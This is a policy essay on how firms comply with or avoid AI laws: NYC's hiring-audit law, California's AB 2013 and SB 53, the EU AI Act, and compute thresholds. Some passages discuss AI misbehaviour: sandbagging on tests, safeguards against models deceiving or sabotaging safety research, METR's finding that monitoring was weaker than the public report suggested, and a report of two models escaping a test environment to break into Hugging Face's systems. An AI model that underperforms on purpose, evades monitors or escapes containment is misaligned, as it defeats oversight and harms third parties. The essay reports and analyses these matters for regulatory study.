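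Nobody knows how many of the 391 employers the law covered, so these numbers cannot establish mass disobedience, even though they look like it. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers use the same program to score applications. One gives the score 40% of the weight and an interview and a written test 30% each, while the other weights all three equally. The law applies only to the first, but an applicant would see the same form from both.

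Each employer decides for itself whether it is covered and does not have to tell anyone what it decided. *Null Compliance* lists seven possible reasons for a missing document, with different legal consequences.

| Why a document might be missing | Does this break the law? |
|---|---|
| The employer uses no such tool | No |
| It uses one but has not heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
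| It has decided that the law does not cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it already uses a covered tool |
| It has an audit but is withholding it | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It sends candidates the notice by email or post | No |
| It put the documents where few people would find them | Possibly, because the audit summary must be conspicuous |

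The researchers call this situation null compliance. They cannot tell how many of the employers that do not visibly comply are breaking the law. Of the 26 employers that answered their emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Two of the other three supplied an audit, and the third said it had chosen not to use such tools for jobs in New York.

The sample is also limited largely to employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The students did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that an employer sent only to applicants.

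The audits that employers did publish give a stronger reason for suspicion. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, tools on the market fall below that level. Several said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the audit. One employer had published an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, then removed it before the Cornell study began. The employer did not reply to the researchers, and may have removed the audit because it had stopped using the tool.

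Employers had a financial reason to withhold bad results. The city's penalty of up to $1,500 a day is at most $547,500 a year for a single violation, while a published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case. Since 2025 that risk has come mostly from private lawsuits, because the president ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on such statistics.

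An employer that withholds the audit of a covered tool is simply not complying, and is hiding it. Changing how much weight a tool gets so that it falls outside the law is closer to hostile compliance, although it may also serve the law's purpose by reducing the software's influence over who gets hired. Some employers were probably confused. One posted an audit with a long disclaimer saying that the law did not apply to its tool. Others announced that they did not rely solely on such tools, apparently unaware that this is not enough to exempt them.

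The best explanation for why outsiders cannot tell these employers apart is that the law is poorly drafted. The researchers recommend that it cover any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result, and that employers file their audits in one public collection. Even requiring employers to state "we use no covered tool" when that is true would help, because an employer that said nothing would then be violating the law, and one that made the statement falsely would clearly be violating it.

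### The state's audit of the city agency

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of how DCWP had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller concluded that enforcement was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, explains that these concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, their data and methods, and where companies had posted the results.

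The 17 are potential violations, and one company could account for several, so more than half of the 32 companies did not necessarily break the law. DCWP had also taken the companies from lists, compiled at Cornell and by the American Civil Liberties Union, of employers that had published audits, so these employers had visibly tried to comply. If the Comptroller's staff were right, some of them fell short, perhaps through inexperience with a new kind of audit, but the comparison cannot show how many other employers published nothing when they should have.

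DCWP would learn about silent employers mainly through complaints, and few complaints reached it. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 line, 75% of their calls about hiring tools never got to the agency. One caller was told to complain to the employer. DCWP replied that it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That lack of evidence carries little weight, because the agency had missed most of the potential problems in documents it had already read and the 311 line was not reliably passing complaints on to it.

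DCWP agreed to carry out ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to check whether companies renew their audits every year and to consult the city's technology office, whose expertise it had hardly used. But it declined to fully investigate the 17 potential violations, to study why complaints were so rare, or to set up a process for finding violations without complaints. *Null Compliance* had attributed the lack of such investigations to the law, saying it gave DCWP no power to start them, but the Comptroller concluded that DCWP had that power and rarely used it.

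DCWP has since become more aggressive overall. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes the first ten months of its new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the FTC. He has more money and staff, a new division for research and data analysis, and an interest in algorithmic decisions. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that his AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. The City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how automated hiring tools affect employees. So far none of this has produced a prominent case under Local Law 144, and employers still decide for themselves whether the law covers them.

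### California's training data law

California's AB 2013 avoids part of this problem, because a company that offers a chatbot to the public cannot easily deny having one. Since 1 January 2026, developers have had to post a summary of the data they used to build any generative AI system released or substantially changed since January 2022. According to Goodwin (2026), the summary must cover 12 categories of information, including the data's sources and approximate size, whether it contains personal information or copyrighted work, and whether the developer bought or licensed it.

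The law requires a "high-level summary", but it is unclear how much a developer must say. A company might write that it used public web pages, licensed material, data from users and synthetic data. Readers would learn little from this, because it is true of almost any large language model. But it would be hard to call it a violation until a court had decided how much detail a "high-level summary" must include.

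According to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, several leading companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, were working to comply with the California law. CAIDP, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, supports the law and cites these companies as evidence that compliance is possible. Their participation shows that developers could publish something without obvious harm to their business, but not whether what they published is detailed enough. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, noted in January that the state had not yet enforced the law, so it had not tested whether such disclosures are sufficient.

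xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, challenged the law in court on 29 December 2025, three days before it took effect. The company called it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It claimed that the state was taking its property without compensation and forcing it to speak. It also made a claim under the Fourteenth Amendment, arguing that the law was too vague.

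In early March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training-transparency law while xAI's challenge continues (PPC Land, 2026). He found that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). To show that a summary would destroy a trade secret, a company has to explain, at least to the judge in private, what the secret is and which of the summary's 12 categories would reveal it.

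xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit and called the decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. In July the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, filed a brief on the other side. It argued in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that such laws can break the large developers' monopoly on information about their systems.

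xAI's lawsuit is nearly the opposite of hostile compliance, because the company openly told a court that it objected to the duty instead of pretending to accept it. The law remained in force after the March ruling, so the suit has not paused that duty. The appeal could still weaken the law without striking it down. If the judges uphold it because a "high-level summary" reveals so little, developers will be able to quote them to defend very general statements.

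### The EU code of practice and training data summaries

The EU AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's July 2025 template for this summary is more specific than California's list. Developers have to name their largest public datasets and list the top 10% of domains by the volume of text and images collected from them. Small companies have a lighter duty. A copyright holder could use the list to see whether a developer had collected material from a particular large site.

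The duty began on 2 August 2025 for new models, but models already on the market have until August 2027. The Commission's guidelines treat later versions that the same company builds from one large training run as the same model. A developer may therefore release a product under a new name in 2026 and say that it is a version of an early 2025 model. Outsiders usually do not know which training run a product came from, so they cannot tell whether a missing summary is late. This is another case of null compliance, though it should largely disappear after the August 2027 deadline.

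The code of practice for general-purpose AI is a separate, voluntary document that the Commission published in July 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies that sign can use it to show that they meet the Act's requirements. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among those that signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and criticised the rest, especially the copyright chapter. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

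Neither refusal broke the law, but the Act binds a company whether it signs or not, so Meta and xAI have to show by other means that they comply. xAI has consistently objected to disclosure about training data, in both Europe and California. Signing is not good evidence of compliance, because it requires little of a company at the time. The Commission could not enforce these duties until August 2026, so it has had only four months to test what the signatories do.

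The 2025 *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, is the best independent measure of disclosure, though it covers more than either law. It scored large developers out of 100 on how much they publish about their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and the companies were especially secretive about training data. Part of the fall may come from changes to the criteria and the set of companies. The researchers also measured openness rather than compliance, and they finished before California's law took effect. Still, the result gives no sign that the prospect of these laws had made developers more open.

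### SB 53 and OpenAI's safety framework

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. These frameworks must explain how the developers will prevent catastrophic harm from their models. The law also protects whistleblowers and forbids misleading statements about compliance, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

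Each developer writes its own framework, so how strict the rule is depends on the company it binds. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. This is lawful, but readers have to check which document contains a promise to know whether the state can enforce it. A developer could also keep its most demanding promises in the voluntary document.

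The first public accusation came within six weeks, after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in February 2026. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, OpenAI's safety report on the model, described this as the first launch the company was treating as "High" capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without these safeguards.

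OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the safeguards were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had used the model's safety report to clarify it. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, answered that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

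This is a weaker version of the argument that Apple and Meta made about European law. Those companies could blame legislators or regulators for unclear rules, whereas OpenAI wrote this rule itself and could have clarified it before the release. SB 53 allows a developer to change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, similarly said that the law only requires companies to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

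OpenAI also treated two uncertainties differently. It classified the model as High in cybersecurity without definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold. It had no definitive test for long-range autonomy either, but it concluded from substitute tests that the model fell short, which spared it the extra safeguards. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led the world on benchmarks for autonomous work. OpenAI's experts may still have been right, since completing separate benchmark tasks is not the same as sustained independent work.

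This was plain non-compliance if the Midas Project reads the framework correctly, but if OpenAI does, the company complied with a badly written document of its own. Calling it hostile compliance would require evidence that OpenAI adopted the narrow reading to avoid the safeguards. Emails or drafts from before the launch could settle that, as they did in Apple's case. California's attorney general can investigate, but his office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation, and no enforcement action over the release has become public.

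A second accusation followed in July 2026, about a more capable model that OpenAI was using internally. According to Fortune (2026), Calvin and Johnston both said the model appeared to have reached "Critical", the framework's highest level for cybersecurity. Calvin said the framework requires safeguards at that level before development can continue. Johnston stressed that the model had operated independently, the ability that OpenAI had found GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. In August, a group of state attorneys general asked OpenAI for records of its models' intrusions into other computer systems and for its policies on testing models safely. The request could produce the internal evidence that was missing in February, though it is not a finding that OpenAI broke a law.

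### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex depended on public documents. Anthropic has let outsiders compare some of its public claims with private material. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with parts redacted, assessed the danger from its models as of July. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, read the unredacted version.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the claim that models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions. Their best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not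 confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

The most useful finding for judging published documents is that the reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested, after seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. Someone who read only the published report would have reached the same conclusion about the overall risk but would have been too confident in one of the reasons for it. A checklist of required headings would not have revealed this, because the report included a section on monitoring.

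Two further METR reviews, both from November, came from a project with much wider access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk was low in July but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help competitors move faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk and describe the kinds of evidence that were missing, so readers can tell what they are unable to check for themselves.

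None of this is evidence of bad faith. A company may have good reasons to withhold examples of failed monitoring, since they could help someone evade it. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review but removed nothing from it. It has also published facts against its own interest. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post by someone who read all 186 pages, notes that the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The company also disclosed a gap in one of its automated filters that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. In *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR had also criticised Anthropic's previous report, from February, for not adequately supporting its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

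METR also described the October review as relatively lightweight, and the reviewers saw only the internal report, not the data behind it. Because Anthropic agreed to the reviews, the public knows more about the weaknesses in its safety case than about those of developers that allowed no outside review. Ranking companies by the number of published criticisms would therefore penalize the more open ones.

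### Duties that begin in 2027

From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks, as California does, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. The state has already opened registration, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). If the state publishes the list of registered developers, registration should reduce null compliance, because the public could compare the list with the frameworks posted. This comparison would still miss a company that wrongly believes it is exempt, because the company would neither register nor post a framework.

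Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028. Until then, outsiders who want to check a developer's safety claims against its internal records will generally need an invitation, as METR did.

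## Predicting how firms will respond to AI laws

Regulators have decided very few cases under AI laws, so anyone who wants to know how developers will respond has to forecast it. One method is to read a statute as an opponent would, looking for ways around it. Another is to extrapolate from how technology firms responded to earlier laws. Reading a statute adversarially can reveal strategies that no firm has tried yet, but it cannot show that any firm would use them.

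### An adversarial reading of the EU AI Act

Yew and colleagues call their method red teaming, a term from computer security for attacking a system to find its weaknesses. They sort strategies by what a firm would gain. The most ambitious strategies take a product outside the AI Act's scope. Others fit it into an exemption or place it in a category with lighter duties under the act.

| Aim | Example | Historical parallel | Proposed remedy |
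|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the act's scope | Put a person between the AI's output and the final decision, and call the result human judgment | When the EU regulated genetically modified crops, seed producers altered crops with radiation and chemicals instead | Clarify in amendments or technical standards that the act covers such arrangements |
| Fit an exemption | Release a model as open source but withhold what others need to use it | Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research | Specify in standards what an open-source developer must release |
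| Fit a lighter category | Present a product for schools as a general-purpose model | Chrysler designed a family car to count as a light truck | Require independent risk assessments, and set standards for benchmarks and for counting computation |

The parallels vary in strength. EU law expressly exempted crops bred by older mutation methods, so the seed producers may have done what legislators intended. The whaling case is closer to hostile compliance, and it also shows that a court can reject a party's description of its own activity. In 2014 the International Court of Justice found that Japan's Antarctic programme did not qualify as scientific research.

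Yew and colleagues relied on such precedents because they found little documented avoision under the AI Act itself. One of their few contemporary signs was a proposal by Workday, which sells hiring software, that AI laws should apply only where a tool is the "controlling" factor in a decision. This resembles the definition that lets employers in New York City decide they are exempt. But Workday was lobbying over future laws, and the taxonomy doesn't include such lobbying.

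Their economic argument also fits small firms better than large ones. They cite estimates that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, or raise development costs by up to 17%. A start-up might redesign a product to save €400,000, but for a developer with €10 billion in annual revenue, that is 0.004% of sales. A company of that size would need another reason to avoid the act, such as keeping its methods secret or releasing a model sooner.

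### What the act's text already prevents

Having a person make the final decision is unlikely to take a product outside the act, because the act's definition of an AI system includes software that only makes recommendations. Commission guidelines from February 2025 add that a system is autonomous enough to qualify if it generates an output that no human controlled or exactly specified, even if a person supplied the input.

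A provider that relies on a human reviewer to avoid regulation has a better chance of arguing that its system is not high-risk than that the act doesn't cover it at all. A system with a sensitive use can escape the high-risk duties if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task, and the provider itself assesses whether it qualifies. However, the provider must document its reasoning and cannot use the exception for a system that profiles people.

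Moving the system abroad would not help much either, because the act applies to foreign providers whose output people use in the EU. According to its preamble, this is meant to prevent circumvention. Yew and colleagues acknowledge this but think a firm could still argue that Europeans receive a foreign employee's decision rather than the AI's output. They mention that Google made a similar argument in a case under Illinois's biometric privacy law, saying the relevant conduct took place on remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the case.

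The open-source exemption is narrower than the taxonomy's example suggests. It does not cover high-risk systems or the most capable general-purpose models, and exempt developers must still meet the duties on copyright and training data summaries. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 also exclude models whose licences forbid commercial use or require payment for access. A developer could still release a model that few others can afford to run, but a model that large would probably be too capable to qualify.

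The research exemption covers only systems that a firm develops and uses for the "sole purpose" of research. The ordinary duties apply once the firm puts a resulting product on the market. Yew and colleagues also worry that firms could use exempt research to keep talented staff away from competitors. Firms can do that with or without an AI law, so it is weak evidence of a loophole.

A company that advertises a tool for marking exams cannot avoid the act's high-risk duties by describing the underlying model as general-purpose. Those duties depend on the system's intended purpose, which the act defines by the provider's advertising and instructions as well as its technical documents. But the company could still partly avoid them by selling a general chatbot without mentioning exams. A school that used the chatbot for marking might then become the legal provider and take on the heavier duties,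 despite knowing far less about the model.

Yew and colleagues also describe sandbagging, in which a developer makes a model do badly on tests so that it seems less capable. They compare it to Volkswagen's emissions software, but Volkswagen broke the law, so sandbagging would probably be concealment too. The Commission can test models itself and fine a developer for giving it incorrect information.

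Most of the proposed remedies depend on technical standards, which are late. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for standards on high-risk systems and had published only one by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. It directs developers to the voluntary code of practice, but only a formal standard gives a firm a legal presumption that it complies.

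### Compute thresholds

Legislators use compute thresholds because a developer can estimate the computation before training starts, while nobody knows exactly what a model can do until later. For an ordinary language model, a common approximation is

training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Parameters are the values that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text the model learns from. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. That is more than twice the EU's threshold for its strictest duties on models but less than a quarter of the American one.

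| Law | Threshold in operations | Who is covered |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | More than 10<sup>23</sup>, if the model can generate language | Any provider on the EU market |
| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | More than 10<sup>25</sup> | Any provider on the EU market, whatever its revenue |
| California SB 53 | More than 10<sup>26</sup> | Any developer of such a model, with the fullest duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
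| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | More than 10<sup>26</sup> | Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue |

The lowest figure comes from Commission guidelines, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. The EU definitions depend on the model, so a start-up with no revenue has the strictest duties if its model is large enough.

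California's law sets thresholds for both training compute and revenue. A company becomes a frontier developer when it trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If the company and its affiliates also have more than $500 million in revenue, it is a *large* frontier developer and must publish a safety framework. Counting affiliates stops a company from using a subsidiary to escape this requirement, as British companies once did with their debts. But a laboratory with billions in investment and no revenue could train the largest model in the world without having to publish a framework.

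Even when the law covers a developer, most of the developer's duties apply only to its models above the threshold. Suppose a company trains one model with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and another with 8 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and the smaller one is better at breaking into computers. The law requires the company to have a framework, but the framework must cover only the larger model.

Anthropic's disclosures in December 2026 suggest that this is a practical problem. Its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* in response to an OpenAI proposal for common limits on AI development. He stated that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports. These included some models that advanced the frontier of what AI can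 do. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) writes that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks. That makes it comparable with California's threshold, which also counts later training.

Anthropic is probably still a frontier developer. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to that post that the statement is consistent with the company's Mythos and Fable models having used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If they did, California's law covers the company but not most of the models it released this year.

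A law can miss capable models in this way even when developers act in good faith. Computation costs money, so developers try to get more ability out of each operation whether or not a law counts operations. If the computation needed for a given level of ability halved every year, matching a model that took 10<sup>26</sup> operations when a law passed would take 10<sup>25</sup> a little over three years later. Equally capable models would fall below the law's threshold unless it was lowered.

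Efficient training can meet all three parts of the test for avoision. The developer complies with the law's wording, a capable model is exempt from duties that legislators meant for capable models, and the developer saves money. The test would therefore flag even a company that had never thought about the threshold. A cluster of models just under the limit, which is what He's simulation measured, would be better evidence of avoidance. Anthropic's statement that many of its models used "considerably less" than 10<sup>26</sup> operations suggests that avoidance is not the explanation.

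Anthropic has also asked for a stricter rule. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had called a training-compute threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOPs a starting point when it supported SB 53 and had proposed 10<sup>25</sup> since June 2026, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believes the company trains models more efficiently. The large laboratories usually keep their training figures secret, so outsiders cannot check that comparison and often cannot tell whether a particular model is covered.

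McCandlish added that relying on a compute threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. 凤凰网 gives no compute figure for those models, so his example is hard to verify.

The EU's lower threshold will cover more models, and the Commission can also designate a model below it based on its abilities, number of users and other criteria. California has no such power. A state agency reviews the definitions each year, but only the legislature can change them. Developers can also reduce the computation counted towards a threshold through distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Under the AI Act's preamble, the computation used to generate those outputs counts, but it is not clear whether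 the computation used to train the larger model does. Decentralised training, spread over many machines, is also harder to measure, although the Commission's guidelines explain how to estimate computation from either the hardware or the model's design.

Replacing compute with another single measure would create new gaps. OpenAI's proposal relies partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a developer could stay within a limit on loss and still make its model much more capable.

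### Comparing AI laws with earlier ones

An earlier law's enforcement history is a better guide to how firms will respond to an AI law when the two laws are similar. The table compares the features that mattered most in the earlier cases.

| Feature | GDPR | Digital Markets Act | AI Act, general-purpose models | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides coverage | The firm, subject to review | The Commission | The developer, but the Commission can designate systemic-risk models | The developer |
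| Maximum fine | €20 million or 4% of turnover, whichever is higher | 10% of turnover, or 20% for repeated breaches | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |
| Who can complain | People whose data a firm uses | Anyone can inform the Commission, which need not act | Companies that build on the model | Anyone can report a safety incident to the state |
| Required independent audit | No | Only of consumer profiling | No | No |
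| General anti-circumvention clause | No | Yes | No | No |

A company with €10 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to €300 million under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, €400 million under the GDPR, and €1 billion for a first breach of the Digital Markets Act. California's maximum fine is far smaller, at $1 million, which a developer just above the law's $500 million revenue threshold takes in about every 18 hours.

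The Commission can do more than fine model developers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, get access to models for testing and order corrective measures, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also order a developer to take a model off the market, according to 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai. If a model brought in €100 million a month, withdrawing it for four months would cost the company in the example more than the maximum fine. In the deterrence model, such an order, unlike a fine, shortens the time a firm profits from its conduct.

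The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, has 36 staff according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, or 38 according to McNeil (2026), *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*. Eight think tanks have asked for 160 by 2030, according to a Czech report, AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). Ireland's data protection authority has 295, but it also supervises shops, schools and hospitals. If the AI Office had a dozen frontier developers to watch, it would have about three officials for each. A more serious limit is that those officials have to understand systems that the developers know much better.

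Regulators also depend on developers for information. Brando Benifei, one of the members of the European Parliament who steered the AI Act through, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face incident from "a company blog post", 高 reports. That was days before the Commission's enforcement powers began. On 24 August the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those with systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers, calls the approach before August very cooperative. Enforcement of the Digital Markets Act also began with informal talks. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by October critics in Europe were already complaining about the pace and resourcing of AI Act enforcement.

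Developers also have more influence over what their duties mean than gatekeepers do. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, argues that the AI Office enforces rules whose definitions come partly from the developers, who choose what counts as safe and when to stop testing. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make developers disclose these choices but would not dictate them. This would help outsiders compare companies, but a developer could disclose a poor choice and keep it, just as employers in New York City can publish a poor audit result and keep using the audited tool.

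Workarounds are safer for firms under the AI Act than under the Digital Markets Act, because the AI Act has no general anti-circumvention clause. The Commission would have to show that a workaround breached a particular duty. The missing clause may matter less for systemic-risk models, because their developers have to assess and reduce the risks, and a superficial assessment can itself be a breach. The closest precedent is Temu's fine for a generic risk assessment. If developers behave like the large platforms, their first assessments will be formally complete but contain little specific to their own models.

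Outside audits would make such documents easier to check, but the record under the Digital Services Act is discouraging because platforms choose and pay their auditors. The AI Act requires no independent audit of general-purpose models, although its voluntary code calls for signatories to use outside evaluators in many cases.

### Current dates and postponements

The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI amended the AI Act in 2026. It delayed the duties for high-risk AI systems by 12 or 16 months but did not change the main dates for general-purpose models.

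| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission enforcement of those duties, and most transparency rules for AI systems |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without consent or child abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
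| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and education, originally due in August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products, originally due in August 2027 |

The missing standards were one reason for the delay. They give firms a better defence than Apple or Meta had, because the authorities failed to produce the detailed instructions they had promised. National governments were late too. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would be their contact point for enforcement, 高 reports.

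A postponement also gives firms more time without their having to make a legal argument or risk a fine, and it gives them reason to hope for another. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the act's requirements for high-risk systems are excessive and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". In her view, the EU mostly gave itself more time. If she is right, firms will face the same problems in December 2027. Until then, nobody can test the prediction that they will move products out of the high-risk category.

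### Where the analogy fails

The GDPR applies to millions of organisations, so researchers can estimate how a typical website behaves. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, and their decisions may depend on one chief executive or one investor. The Digital Markets Act's seven gatekeepers are closer in number, but they differed, for example, in how far they extended their changes beyond the EU. Predictions about AI developers therefore have to be company-specific, and average responses to data protection law are of little use.

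Some AI companies ask for regulation. Anthropic has proposed a lower compute threshold. It also plans to let independent evaluators from several organisations work inside the company with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. A firm planning hostile compliance would have little reason to invite people who could expose it. But the plan is voluntary, so Anthropic could end it.

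A firm's willingness to accept scrutiny is better evidence that it will comply than its calls for regulation. In March 2019 Mark Zuckerberg called for new internet regulation and for more countries to adopt rules like the GDPR, while Facebook was relying on a legal basis that European authorities later rejected. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that large technology companies tend to shape the rules meant to constrain them, and that laws written for one technology are brittle. The ageing compute thresholds support the claim about brittleness. The claim about large companies fits these state laws less clearly, because a $500 million revenue threshold makes it harder for large developers to use them against small competitors. The EU's thresholds offer small firms no such protection.

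Dickinson would rely mainly on general law, such as liability for harm, which usually applies after someone has been hurt. This is poorly suited to the worst risks that AI laws address, because some of those harms could be irreversible. After Google has favoured its own shopping service for years, a regulator can still fine it and make it change the search page, but no penalty could make up for a model that helped someone start a pandemic. The outcome checks that worked best in He's simulation would also come too late for a rare catastrophe, although smaller incidents like the one at Hugging Face can serve as warnings. Several generations of models would also come out during a delay of three years, about the median for large Irish inquiries.

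A catastrophe would hurt AI developers too, which gives them some reason to be careful that Apple did not have when it set its fees. But a company that bears only part of the damage will still take more risk than the public would want, especially if it fears a competitor will release a model first.

Earlier enforcement also depended heavily on companies and people who had been harmed. Epic Games and Spotify wanted lower payment fees, hotels wanted more visits to their websites, and noyb could find users whose data Meta had taken. Competitors don't lose sales when an AI firm writes a weak safety report, and the public is unlikely to know when a risk assessment omits something.

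The AI Office's complaint channels only partly make up for this. Companies that build products on a model can complain if its developer breaks the rules for general-purpose models, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). These companies have a commercial interest in good technical documentation but less interest in whether the developer has properly studied catastrophic risks. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* notes that they must also identify themselves. They may not want to anger a supplier, a fear some businesses also had about gatekeepers. Members of the public can complain too, but only about AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank.

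Employees are most likely to know that a safety report is misleading. The AI Office has opened a secure whistleblower tool for people who work with AI providers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. It is the only one of the three channels that accepts anonymous reports. Insiders' documents may be the first sign of a violation in AI safety, whereas in competition cases they usually added evidence of motive to conduct that competitors could already see.
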